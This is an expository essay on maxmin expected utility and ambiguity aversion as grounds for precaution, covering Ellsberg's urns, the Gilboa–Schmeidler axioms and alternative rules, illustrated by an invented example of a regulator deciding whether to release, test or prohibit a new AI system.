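# Maxmin expected utility and ambiguity aversion as grounds for precaution

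## Unknown probabilities and the case for caution

Maxmin expected utility is a rule for choosing between options when it is unclear which probabilities are right. A person who follows it considers several probability distributions instead of one, and ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across them. Economists have developed a family of such rules since the 1980s, partly to describe and partly to defend ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. The rules matter for precaution because the chance of a disaster is often itself in dispute. Someone who gives extra weight to the unfavourable estimates will often pay more to avoid the disaster than someone who uses a single best guess.

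### Expected utility and the sure-thing principle

Decision theorists describe a problem in a few standard terms. A state is one way the world might turn out, in as much detail as the decision needs. An option attaches an outcome to every state. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is in the eyes of the person choosing. A prior is a probability distribution over the states, held before new evidence arrives. To find the expected utility of an option f, multiply the utility of its outcome in each state s by the prior probability of that state, and add up the results:

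EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

Under expected utility theory, a person should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted sum of utilities. For example, a bet might pay $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red and nothing otherwise. If winning $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the bet's expected utility is the probability of drawing red.

This leaves open where the prior comes from when there are no balls in an urn to count. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the most influential answer in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). He starts from preferences between options and lays down postulates that those preferences should satisfy. If a person's preferences satisfy them, the person chooses as though maximising expected utility under exactly one prior, which an observer can work out from the person's bets. Savage knew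 that people often break the postulates. He wanted them chiefly as a standard, to "police my own decisions for consistency", much as people use logic to find contradictions among their beliefs.

Much of the argument depends on one postulate, which formalizes what Savage calls the sure-thing principle. He illustrates the principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Under the formal postulate, if two options have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome should not change the preference between them, because those states give no reason to prefer either option. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily, except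 perhaps the requirement that preferences form a consistent ranking.

### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes a pair of choices in which many careful people reject the principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. You choose first between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

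| Bet | Red (30) | Black (unknown) | Yellow (unknown) | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 30 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 60 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 30 to 90 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 60 |

The usual choices are I over II and IV over III. Both favour the bet with a known number of winning balls, and no single prior can produce them. Suppose a person has one prior and expects b black balls. The chance of winning is then 30/90 with bet I, b/90 with bet II, (90 − b)/90 with bet III and 60/90 with bet IV. Choosing I over II requires b to be less than 30, but choosing IV over III requires 60 to be greater than 90 − b, so b must be more than 30.

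In the table, bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow. Raising that payment to $100 turns I into III and II into IV. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers I to II should prefer III to IV.

Ellsberg's other example has two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix. A prior that fitted these preferences would have to give red and black each a probability below one half in the unknown urn, so the two would not add up to one. Drawing a small sample from the unknown urn, say one red ball and one black, hardly changed the pattern. Many people still preferred the known urn when the colour they were betting on had slightly unfavourable odds of 49 to 51 there.

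Ellsberg put these hypothetical questions mostly to colleagues, so the answers are poor evidence of how common the pattern is. He wanted instead to learn whether reasonable people would stand by their choices after seeing the conflict with Savage's postulates. Some never broke the postulates, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, was inclined to break them but felt guilty and went back to the analysis. The economist Jacob Marschak broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Savage himself still broke them when Ellsberg last tested him. A minority made the opposite choices, II over I and III over IV, which conflict with the sure-thing principle just as much.

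### Risk and ambiguity

The distinction behind the urns is older than Ellsberg. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) uses "risk" only for cases where the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, either from calculation or from past statistics. He uses "uncertainty" for cases where the distribution is not known, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Economists now tend to call uncertainty in this sense ambiguity. Knight thought that the difference did not affect conduct in a single isolated case. If a man who knew nothing about the mix of colours in an urn had to bet, he would treat them as equally likely. Ellsberg's respondents contradicted Knight on this point.

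Ellsberg also widened the idea by making ambiguity depend on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how far its sources agree. Ambiguity can therefore be high even where there is plenty of information. His examples include the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. The probability of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI is in dispute both for Knight's reason, that there are no past cases to count, and for Ellsberg's, that informed people give widely different estimates.

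Ambiguity aversion is different from risk aversion, and a person could have either without the other. Someone who takes $50 for certain over a fair coin toss for $100 is averse to risk. Expected utility theory can explain this choice while keeping the probabilities at one half, because the second $50 may add less utility than the first. Diminishing utility can't explain the urn choices. Every urn bet pays either $100 or nothing, so the contradiction remains whatever utilities a person gives the two amounts, as long as more money is better.

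### What the precautionary principle needs

The best-known official statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle does not specify how much a government should spend, or how it should compare a disputed threat with a cost that is certain.

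Making the principle precise has proved difficult. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a version by the philosopher Martin Peterson, a critic of the principle. Under this version, people should prefer whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe, and rank two options equally if catastrophe is equally likely under both. Suppose two medical treatments each kill one patient in a hundred, but the first cures most of the others while the second leaves most of them as ill as before. Peterson's version ranks the treatments equally, which nobody would accept. A defender could drop the part about ties, but Stewart proves that a second version without it also conflicts with plausible conditions on choice. These results hold even if some likelihoods or some outcomes cannot be compared.

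Another candidate is maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst possible outcome is best, regardless of probabilities. Imagine an urn with a million balls, one of them white, and a choice between a certain $1 and a ticket that pays $100 unless the white ball is drawn. The ticket might pay nothing, so a person following maximin would take the dollar. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued on similar grounds that the rule leads to absurd decisions.

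Maximin can also fail to give any guidance. All four bets on Ellsberg's three-colour urn have the same worst outcome, $0, so the rule ranks them equally and cannot explain why people prefer some to others. A regulator would face the same problem if every option, including the cautious one, could conceivably end in the same disaster. Maximin makes most sense for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities. Ellsberg thought such complete ignorance was rare or non-existent, though considerable ignorance is fairly common.

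Expected utility with one prior has the opposite weakness, because it requires more knowledge than people may have. In the three-colour urn, the natural single prior gives red and black one third each. The figure for red comes from counting balls, and the figure for black comes from having no reason to favour either unknown colour, but the formula treats both figures the same way. Savage acknowledged that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and that his theory could not express this.

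In *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010) give the practical case of climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in average surface temperature after a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. It matters a great deal for policy, but many research groups have published probability distributions for it that are inconsistent with one another. Millner and colleagues think the spread among these distributions shows how little is known, and that an economist who averaged them or chose the one that looks best would discard this information.

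A defender of the single prior can reasonably reply, as Ellsberg acknowledges, that the pessimistic estimates already count in the average, each with the weight it deserves, so giving them more weight afterwards counts them twice. Ellsberg's cautious person answers that the average itself is in doubt. It might change almost hourly with mood, while the worst expectation that still looks reasonable is much steadier. When the stakes are high, the cautious person would rather accept a slightly lower expected value, as calculated from their best guess, than depend on that guess entirely. This explains why someone might want to be cautious, but it does not yet show that the caution is rational.

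### A position between maximin and expected utility

Rules over sets of priors are meant to fall between expected utility and maximin. Maxmin expected utility gives the same answers as expected utility if the set contains one prior, and the same answers as maximin if it contains every possible prior. With the set of priors consistent with what is known about the urn, the rule yields the usual choices, because the lowest number of winning balls is 30 for bet I against 0 for bet II, and 60 for bet IV against 30 for bet III. Ellsberg thought that a person who looked only at the worst reasonable expectation would ignore any evidence about which priors are more plausible, so his own rule combined that expectation with the best guess.

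It is harder to say whether such a rule is principled or just a convenient compromise. Almost any policy will look right under some set of priors, so an analyst who is free to choose the set can pick one that supports the conclusion they already want. The rule is principled only if the set follows from the evidence and the reasons for giving bad cases extra weight survive the defender's reply. The user must also choose a degree of ambiguity aversion, which evidence about the world does not settle. This is especially difficult for a regulator, who can't just consult their own attitude as a private person can, because they act for millions of people whose attitudes differ.

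In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak (2023) separates two arguments for precaution. The first appeals to unknown probabilities, and the second supports giving more weight to bad scenarios even when their probabilities are precise. Buchak thinks the second is a better foundation for the precautionary principle. If that is right, resolving the ambiguity would not remove the case for caution.

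To apply a rule of this kind to a real threat, an analyst has to choose and defend the rule, turn divergent estimates into a set of priors, and then decide how much ambiguity aversion to assume and whose attitude it should reflect. The analyst can then solve the problem, but will need to revise the answer as evidence arrives.

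## Applying the maxmin expected utility rule

Maxmin expected utility owes its standard form to two economists. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, listed conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as though following the rule. A journal version appeared in 1989. In the formula, C is a set of priors, and the value of an option f is its lowest expected utility under any prior in C:

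V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

The person prefers f to g if V(f) is higher than V(g). The rule takes the minimum separately for each option, so the prior that gives f its lowest expected utility may differ from the prior that gives g its lowest.

In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, if winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, the rule gives bets I to IV values of 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Bet II, on black, does worst if the urn has no black balls, and bet III, on red or yellow, does worst if it has no yellow ones. The same urn cannot lack both colours, so the rule has to use a different prior for each of these two bets.

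### The axioms

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, an option may lead in each state to a lottery with known probabilities instead of a fixed outcome, which makes it possible to mix options. An equal mixture of options f and g gives the person, in each state, a 50% chance of f's outcome in that state and a 50% chance of g's. A sure option gives the same outcome, or the same lottery, in every state.

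Four of the six axioms are familiar from expected utility theory:

- **Weak order.** The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons form a consistent ranking.
- **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse than g.
- **Monotonicity.** If f gives a result at least as good as g in every state, f is at least as good as g overall.
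- **Non-degeneracy.** The person is not indifferent between all options.

If f is a gain, g the status quo and h a disaster, the continuity axiom implies that some known chance of the disaster, perhaps a minute one, is worth accepting for the gain. A person who regards the disaster as infinitely bad would violate the axiom.

The remaining two axioms, certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion, replace the classical independence axiom, which is this framework's counterpart of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under classical independence, a person who prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third option h to the same mixture of g with h. Certainty-independence requires this only when h is a sure option.

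The urn shows how much weaker certainty-independence is than classical independence. Someone who follows the maxmin rule prefers a bet on red, worth 1/3, to a bet on black, worth 0. Mixing each bet equally with a sure $100 raises the values to 2/3 and 1/2 and preserves the order. Mixing each bet equally with a bet on yellow instead reverses it. The mixture of red and yellow is worth only 1/6 if there are no yellow balls. The mixture of black and yellow is worth 1/3 however many of the 60 non-red balls are black, because each of those balls gives a one-half chance of winning. Classical independence forbids this reversal, but certainty-independence allows it because a bet on yellow is not a sure option.

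Gilboa and Schmeidler object to classical independence because it doesn't account for hedging. A bet on yellow does well exactly where a bet on black does badly, so combining them removes the ambiguity, while combining yellow with red does not. A sure option can't hedge anything. They also think a mixture with a sure option is easier to picture, so a person is less likely to change their mind about f and g.

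The uncertainty aversion axiom makes hedging attractive. If a person is indifferent between f and g, a mixture of the two must be at least as good as either. The bets on black and yellow are each worth 0, but their equal mixture is worth 1/3. The axiom is still used well outside economics. *Axiomatizing Local Asymptotic Minimax Risk* (2026) applies it to a researcher choosing between statistical estimators. A researcher who is indifferent between two estimators should be at least as happy to let a coin decide, because the coin evens out the risk across the possible values of an unknown quantity.

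### From the axioms to a unique set

According to the theorem, a person satisfies all the axioms except perhaps non-degeneracy if and only if some utility function u and some non-empty, closed and convex set C represent their preferences through the maxmin formula. If the person also satisfies non-degeneracy, C is unique. The utility function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

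The proof starts with sure options, which involve only known probabilities. For these options, certainty-independence is the same as classical independence, so the standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the utility function. Continuity and monotonicity then guarantee that for every option there is a sure option the person finds equally good. The option's score is the utility of this sure equivalent, and it depends only on the utilities the option gives in each state.

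Certainty-independence implies that doubling every utility on the list doubles the score, and that adding 5 in every state adds 5 to the score. Uncertainty aversion implies that if you add two lists together state by state, the score of the combined list is at least the sum of the separate scores. Given these properties, each option has a prior under which its expected utility equals its score and every other option has an expected utility no lower than its own score. The set C consists of these priors, along with their weighted averages and limits. No prior in C gives an option an expected utility below its score, and at least one gives an expected utility equal to it, so the score is the lowest expected utility over C.

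Uniqueness follows from a similar argument. Suppose two different closed convex sets represented the same preferences. One of them would contain a prior p that the other lacks. Some option would then have a lower expected utility under p than under any prior in the other set. The two sets would give this option different sure equivalents, which contradicts the assumption.

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Adding these averages to a set of priors never changes the minimum expected utility, because the expected utility under an average of two priors lies between the expected utilities under each. If one expert puts the chance of an accident at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%, the rule gives the same choices whether C contains just those two priors or the whole range between them.

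### The licensing example

The following case and its numbers are invented. A regulator must decide whether to release a new AI system now, test it first or prohibit it. The system is either safe or dangerous. Testing delays the benefits of a safe system but prevents most of the harm from a dangerous one.

| Option | Utility if safe | Utility if dangerous | Expected utility at 0.3% danger | Lowest expected utility, 0.1% to 5% | Worst outcome |
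|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −1000 | **6.97** | −40.5 | −1000 |
| Test first | 6 | −100 | 5.68 | **0.7** | −100 |
| Prohibit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, release has an expected utility of 10(1 − p) − 1000p, or 10 − 1010p. Testing has an expected utility of 6(1 − p) − 100p, or 6 − 106p. A regulator who is confident that p is 0.3% and maximises expected utility should release the system. A regulator who accepts every probability from 0.1% to 5% and follows the maxmin rule should test it. Under maximin, the regulator should prohibit it, since only prohibition rules out a loss.

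Both formulas fall as p rises, so release and testing do worst at the upper end of the range, while prohibition gives 0 for every p. The maxmin choice therefore depends only on the upper bound, q. Release and testing are equally good when 10 − 1010q = 6 − 106q, which gives q = 4/904, or about 0.44%. Testing and prohibition are equally good when 6 − 106q = 0, which gives q = 6/106, or about 5.66%. The regulator should release the system if q is below 0.44%, test it if q is between 0.44% and 5.66%, and prohibit it if q is higher.

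The lower bound does not affect the decision, so evidence that the probability of danger might be only one in a million would not change it as long as 5% stayed in the set. The decision does depend heavily on whether a test is available. Without one, the regulator would release the system up to a q of about 0.99% and prohibit it above that. The utilities matter as much as the probabilities. If a dangerous release had a utility of −10,000 instead of −1000, the threshold between release and testing would fall from 0.44% to about 0.04%.

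### What the set represents

The regulator tests because the set reaches 5%, so it matters whether that figure describes the available information, the regulator's beliefs or the regulator's dislike of ambiguity. The theorem does not settle this, because it derives the set from preferences alone.

Gilboa and Schmeidler offer two interpretations of the set C. The first extends the usual Bayesian account of belief by replacing a single prior with several. The second treats C as the possible probability distributions in a statistical problem, and the theorem then supports the minimax criterion, which the statistician Abraham Wald recommended for cases where no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. The belief interpretation remains common. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the set as the decision maker's beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia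 of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* also uses a set of probabilities to describe a person's belief state.

The rule looks extreme if the set of probabilities is treated purely as information. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, gives the example of an urn with black and white balls in unknown proportion. The information allows any probability of black from 0 to 1, so under the rule a bet on black is worth 0. A person following the rule would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones, which seems far too cautious.

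One reply is that beliefs can go beyond the information, just as they do for a Bayesian who settles on one half. Someone whose set runs from 0.4 to 0.6 would be willing to bet on the unknown urn. But as Hill points out, a person might use this narrower set either because they know or believe something more about the urn or because they tolerate ambiguity better. Their choices could be the same in both cases. Economists usually call one person more averse to ambiguity than another if the first turns down an uncertain option for a sure one whenever the second would. For two people with the same utility function, this holds exactly when the more averse person's set contains the other's. A difference in taste therefore shows up as a difference in the set of priors, which makes it hard to maintain that the set represents only beliefs.

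*A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors* (Siniscalchi 2005) shows that even the choice of a set of probabilities depends on the choice of rule. Suppose one person applies the maxmin rule to the three-colour urn, with a probability of black between 1/6 and 1/2. A bet on black is then worth 1/6, and a bet on red or yellow is worth 1/2. Another person allows the full range from 0 to 2/3 but uses a form of the alpha-maxmin rule, with a weight of 3/4 on the lowest expected utility and 1/4 on the highest. This person gives the same values to these two bets and to every other bet on the urn. An observer could therefore describe the same behaviour as extreme caution over a small set or moderate caution over a large one.

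This causes a practical problem for regulators. In climate policy, as Hill notes, experts normally supply the facts while the public or its representatives supply the values. If an expert panel gives the regulator a range of 0.1% to 5%, and the upper figure partly reflects how cautious the panel members feel, the panel has already made part of the policy decision.

Economists have tried to separate the ambiguity a person perceives from the person's attitude towards it. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, derive a set of priors from the preferences that ambiguity does not affect. They interpret this set as the perceived ambiguity and represent the attitude separately. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) models a person who chooses, at a cost, how to perceive the ambiguity. Maxmin expected utility is the special case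 in which only one set of priors is available.

A regulator who receives information from others may find the approach in *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) more useful, which includes that information in the model from the start. The decision maker ranks pairs (P, f), where P is the set of priors that the information allows and f is an option, and can therefore compare the same bet under good and poor information. Under axioms close to those of Gilboa and Schmeidler, the decision maker applies the maxmin rule to a selected set of priors, which need not be P.

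Two further axioms keep the selected set inside P. Under the first, if P contains a single prior, the person cares only about the outcome probabilities that this prior implies. Under the second, a dominance condition, if f is at least as good as g under each prior in P taken alone, f must be at least as good when the person knows only P. Experts can then be responsible for P, and whoever speaks for the public can be responsible for selecting the set within it. With one more technical axiom, one person is more averse to imprecise information than another exactly when the first person's selected set always contains the second's. Unlike the comparison Hill describes, this one works even if their utility functions differ.

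In a more specific version, the person shrinks P towards its centre. An option's value is then

ε × (lowest expected utility over P) + (1 − ε) × (expected utility at the centre)

where ε runs from 0 for someone indifferent to imprecision to 1 for someone who considers all of P. In the licensing example, P runs from 0.1% to 5%, so its centre is 2.55% and the upper end of the selected set is 2.55% + 2.45% × ε. This always lies between the thresholds of 0.44% and 5.66%, so the regulator should test whatever the value of ε. The more general version of the model also allows a reference point elsewhere in P. With the earlier best guess of 0.3% as the reference point, the regulator would release the system only if ε were below about 0.03. In this example, then, the attitude hardly matters once the range is fixed. But Gajdos and colleagues take P as given and offer no theory of how to arrive at it,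 and with disputed estimates of a catastrophe that is most of the work.

### The nesting of expected utility and maximin

Expected utility and maximin are the two extreme cases of the rule. If C contains only one prior, each option has only one expected utility, and the rule picks the option with the highest. If C contains every possible prior, then for each option it includes one that assigns probability 1 to the state where that option does worst. Under that prior, the option's expected utility equals the utility of its worst outcome. No prior can give a lower figure, because an average is never below the smallest number in it. The rule therefore compares options by their worst outcomes, as maximin does.

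For any other set, an option's value lies between the utility of its worst outcome and its expected utility under any prior in C. Adding priors can lower the value but never raise it. In the licensing example, a regulator who starts with only 0.3% and raises the upper bound chooses release at first, then testing, then prohibition. The choice matches maximin's once the upper bound reaches 5.66%, long before the set contains every prior.

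With a suitable set of priors, the regulator picks testing, which neither maximin nor expected utility at 0.3% recommends. The rule can therefore express degrees of caution, but this does not show that its compromise between the two is principled. Anyone can build a formula that has those two rules as its extremes, for instance by taking a weighted average of an option's expected utility under a favourite prior and the utility of its worst outcome.

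The axioms are a better argument, because they specify what a person gives up and what they keep. Someone who moves from expected utility to the maxmin rule gives up independence where options can hedge one another, but keeps a complete and consistent ranking. Whether giving up independence is rational is a further question, but even if it is, the axioms don't favour testing over the other two options. A regulator satisfies all six axioms whether they use only 0.3%, the range up to 5% or every possible prior. The case for an intermediate decision has to come from the reasons for choosing an intermediate set of priors.

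We also can't tell from the licensing decision whether the regulator is averse to ambiguity or just pessimistic. A regulator who maximises expected utility with a single prior of 5% would give each of the three options the same value as the maxmin regulator does, and so would also test. The two regulators can choose differently only when options do worst under different priors.

### Common errors

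The worst prior can differ from one option to another, so it has to be found separately for each. In the licensing example, 5% works for all three original options because none of them does better when the danger is more likely. Suppose a fourth option is to prohibit the system and also inspect other developers for copies of it. The inspections waste a little effort if the system is safe, for a utility of −1, and prevent serious harm if it is dangerous, for a utility of 39. The expected utility is −1 + 40p, which is lowest at 0.1%, where it is −0.96. Testing is still the best option, at 0.7. An analyst who used 5% throughout would value inspections at 1 and wrongly recommend them over testing. Hill makes the same point about an urn, where a bet on white and a bet on black can have different worst priors.

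Analysts can also go wrong by applying the rule to measures one at a time rather than to whole packages. Suppose the regulator can combine inspections, which have a value of −0.96 on their own, with testing, and the utilities add up. The package gives 5 if the system is safe and −61 if it is dangerous, so its expected utility is 5 − 66p. The lowest figure is 1.7, at 5%, compared with 0.7 for testing alone. Inspections are worth adding because they do well in the case where testing does badly. Adding up the separate values gives −0.26, which fails to account for this hedge.

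The 5% is the least favourable prior in the set for the option being evaluated, so reporting it as a forecast is another mistake. The regulator who tests would use 0.1% to evaluate inspections on their own, and has not concluded that the system has a 5% chance of being dangerous.

Changing the baseline can also change the answer. Subtracting the same number from every option's utility in one state does not affect the ranking under expected utility, but it can under the maxmin rule. Suppose the upper bound is 6%. With the original utilities, testing has a lowest expected utility of −0.36, so prohibition is better. Now suppose the analyst measures each outcome by how far it falls short of the best available in the same state, which is 10 if the system is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. The lowest expected values become −9.76 for testing and −9.99 for prohibition, so testing is better. Savage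 proposed a rule based on such shortfalls, known as minimax regret, but Gilboa and Schmeidler state that it is not the criterion their theorem concerns.

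## Choosing a less extreme rule

The maxmin rule values each option only by its worst prior. In the licensing example, it would recommend testing even if a hundred forecasters had put the danger at 0.1% and only one had put it at 5%. Several other rules keep the set of priors but take more of the evidence into account. They differ mainly in what else the user has to supply, such as a best estimate, a weight on the favourable case or a probability for each prior.

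### Ellsberg's weighted rule

Ellsberg proposed a rule of his own in the 1961 paper on the urns. The user supplies an estimated distribution that reflects everything they know, a set of distributions that still seem reasonable, and a number ρ between 0 and 1 for their confidence in the estimate. The value of an option is

ρ × (expected utility under the estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected utility over the set)

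The rule reduces to expected utility when ρ = 1 and to maxmin expected utility when ρ = 0. Ellsberg took the ideas of a best estimate and a confidence parameter from the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann.

He illustrates the rule on the three-colour urn with a utility of 6 for winning, an estimated probability of one third for each colour and ρ = 1/4. Bets I to IV are then worth 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 4, which gives the usual choices of I over II and IV over III. If a small sample from the urn raises ρ to 3/4, the values become 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4. The person still makes the same choices, but would pay less to avoid the ambiguous bets.

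In the licensing example, the regulator's estimate is 0.3% and the set runs from 0.1% to 5%. Write w for the weight on the worst case, which is 1 − ρ:

Release: 6.97(1 − w) − 40.5w = 6.97 − 47.47w

Test first: 5.68(1 − w) + 0.7w = 5.68 − 4.98w

The two are equal when w = 1.29/42.49, or about 3%. A regulator who is less than 97% confident in the estimate, in Ellsberg's sense, should test. Under this rule, prohibition is never the best choice here, because testing is always worth at least 0.7.

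Ellsberg's rule is the maxmin rule applied to a smaller set. Mixing each prior in the original set with the estimate, with weight w on the prior and ρ on the estimate, produces a set closer to the estimate. An option's lowest expected utility over this smaller set equals its value under Ellsberg's rule. A person who follows the rule therefore satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. At the switching point, the smaller set runs from about 0.29% to 0.44%. The model of Gajdos and colleagues has the same form when its reference point is 0.3%, which is why it gave the same threshold of 0.03. The advantage of Ellsberg's rule over plain maxmin is that the user can justify choosing an intermediate set, because the evidence determines the estimate and the outer range, and the user's confidence determines how far to shrink that range.

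However, the rule depends on a best estimate, and the cautious person Ellsberg described suspected that this estimate might change almost hourly. If the estimate were 0.4% instead of 0.3%, the regulator would switch to testing at a weight of about 1%. If it were 0.1%, the regulator wouldn't switch until the weight reached 7%. Ellsberg also noticed that the rule is biased towards familiar strategies, even very risky ones, because people are more confident about the probabilities involved, though he added that this confidence may be self-deception.

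### Alpha-maxmin

The alpha-maxmin rule has no best estimate. It combines the two ends of the range:

α × (lowest expected utility over the set) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over the set)

The economist Leonid Hurwicz had suggested weighting an option's best and worst payoffs in this way. Ellsberg pointed out that this version fails on the urn, as maximin does, because the four bets share their best payoff as well as their worst. Applying the weights to expected utilities solves the problem. Ghirardato, Marinacci and Fabio Maccheroni gave axioms for this form as a special case of their more general model.

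Release and testing both do best at 0.1%, where they have expected utilities of 8.99 and 5.89:

Release: −40.5α + 8.99(1 − α) = 8.99 − 49.49α

Test first: 0.7α + 5.89(1 − α) = 5.89 − 5.19α

They are equal at α = 3.10/44.30, or about 0.07, so a regulator who gives less than about 93% of the weight to the most favourable prior will test.

The meaning of a given α depends on the set of probabilities. In the three-colour urn, α = 1/2 is neutral because the set is symmetric around equal chances of black and yellow. In the licensing example, α = 1/2 amounts to using a probability of 2.55%, more than eight times the best guess of 0.3%, so this regulator is not an optimist. To match expected utility at the best guess, the regulator would need an α of about 0.04.

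This makes alpha hard to measure, and the problem in Siniscalchi's urn example also affects experiments. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50 choices by each of 154 people, who divided a budget among three assets. One asset paid out with a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in unknown proportions. The best-fitting alphas clustered just above 1/2, assuming that people considered every possible split of those two thirds. Suppose someone's alpha on that assumption is 0.55. The same choices fit an alpha of 0.7 if the person considers only probabilities from 1/4 to 5/12 for each uncertain asset, and an alpha of 1 if the range is 0.3 to about 0.37.

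A regulator therefore can't take an alpha measured in a laboratory and apply it to a set built differently. If the upper end of the licensing range were 1% instead of 5%, the switching point would rise from 0.07 to 0.38.

The rule does suit cases where the evidence determines a set of possible distributions and nothing more. In *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider a planner who has enough resources to protect only two of three buildings against an earthquake. The planner could secure two buildings and leave the third to collapse, or give each a two-thirds chance of surviving. The first plan leads to exactly one collapse. The second has the same expected number, but the actual total depends on how the collapses are correlated, which geologists may be unable to estimate. The chance that all three fall together could be as high as one in three. Because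 the planner knows each building's odds but nothing about the correlation, the set of distributions follows directly. Blanchet and colleagues show that in this setting a more equal allocation always brings more ambiguity about the total, and that under the alpha-maxmin rule a preference for equality goes with a liking for ambiguity or for risk.

Choquet expected utility, due to Schmeidler, assigns weights to events instead of starting from priors, and the weights of an event and its opposite need not add up to one. A regulator could give "safe" a weight of 0.95 and "dangerous" a weight of 0.001, leaving 0.049 unassigned. Every option then has the same value as under the maxmin rule with a probability of danger between 0.1% and 5%. Choquet expected utility is a special case of maxmin if the weights satisfy a condition called convexity. In the experiment that Dembo and colleagues analysed,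 the Choquet, maxmin and alpha-maxmin rules all lead to the same formula, so the choices fit all three equally well.

### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use every prior in the set, and not just the extremes. The user gives each prior p a second-order weight μ(p), which is the probability that p is the right one. The value of an option is

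V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ(expected utility of f under p)

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected utility with the weighted average of the priors. If φ is concave, a fall in expected utility matters more than an equal rise, so the person dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot from one prior to another. This is the same mathematics that economists use for risk aversion, one level up.

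For the licensing example, take just two priors, 0.1% and 5%. For them to average 0.3%, the second must have a weight of 0.2/4.9, or about 4.1%. A standard choice of φ is −exp(−θx), where a higher θ means more ambiguity aversion. The values are then

Release: −0.959 exp(−8.99θ) − 0.041 exp(40.5θ)

Test first: −0.959 exp(−5.89θ) − 0.041 exp(−0.7θ)

These numbers are easier to compare after converting each into the sure utility that the regulator would find equally good.

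| θ | Release | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected utility) | **6.97** | 5.68 |
| 0.01 | **6.41** | 5.68 |
| 0.02 | 5.65 | **5.67** |
| 0.03 | 4.64 | **5.67** |
| No limit (maxmin) | −40.5 | **0.7** |

The regulator switches to testing at a θ of about 0.02. The value of testing barely changes at first, because its expected utility differs much less between the two priors (5.89 and 0.7) than that of release (8.99 and −40.5). Millner and colleagues explain the effect of φ using adjusted weights, which show how much each prior counts when someone considers a small change to an option. At θ = 0.02, the weight on the 5% prior rises from 4.1% to about 10% for release, but only to 4.5% for testing.

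Unlike maxmin and alpha-maxmin, this rule can be sensitive to the stakes. If every utility in the licensing example were a tenth as large, a regulator with θ = 0.03 would release the system. Under the other two rules, dividing every utility by ten divides every value by ten and doesn't change the ranking. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2009), in *A more robust definition of multiple priors*, trace this invariance to the certainty-independence axiom, which makes attitudes to ambiguity the same at all levels of utility. Ellsberg's formula has the same limitation if ρ is fixed, although his cautious person would have been happy to rely on the best guess when betting pennies. The drawback of this rule's sensitivity to stakes is that θ has no meaning apart from the scale of the utilities. An analyst who writes 100 and −10,000 in place of 10 and −1000, and rescales the rest to match, must also divide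 θ by ten.

The model's main appeal is that it separates beliefs, in μ, from attitudes, in φ. In the working version of the paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) explain that economists cannot study the effect of greater ambiguity aversion, with people's information unchanged, by enlarging the set of priors in the maxmin rule, because that set reflects both beliefs and attitudes.

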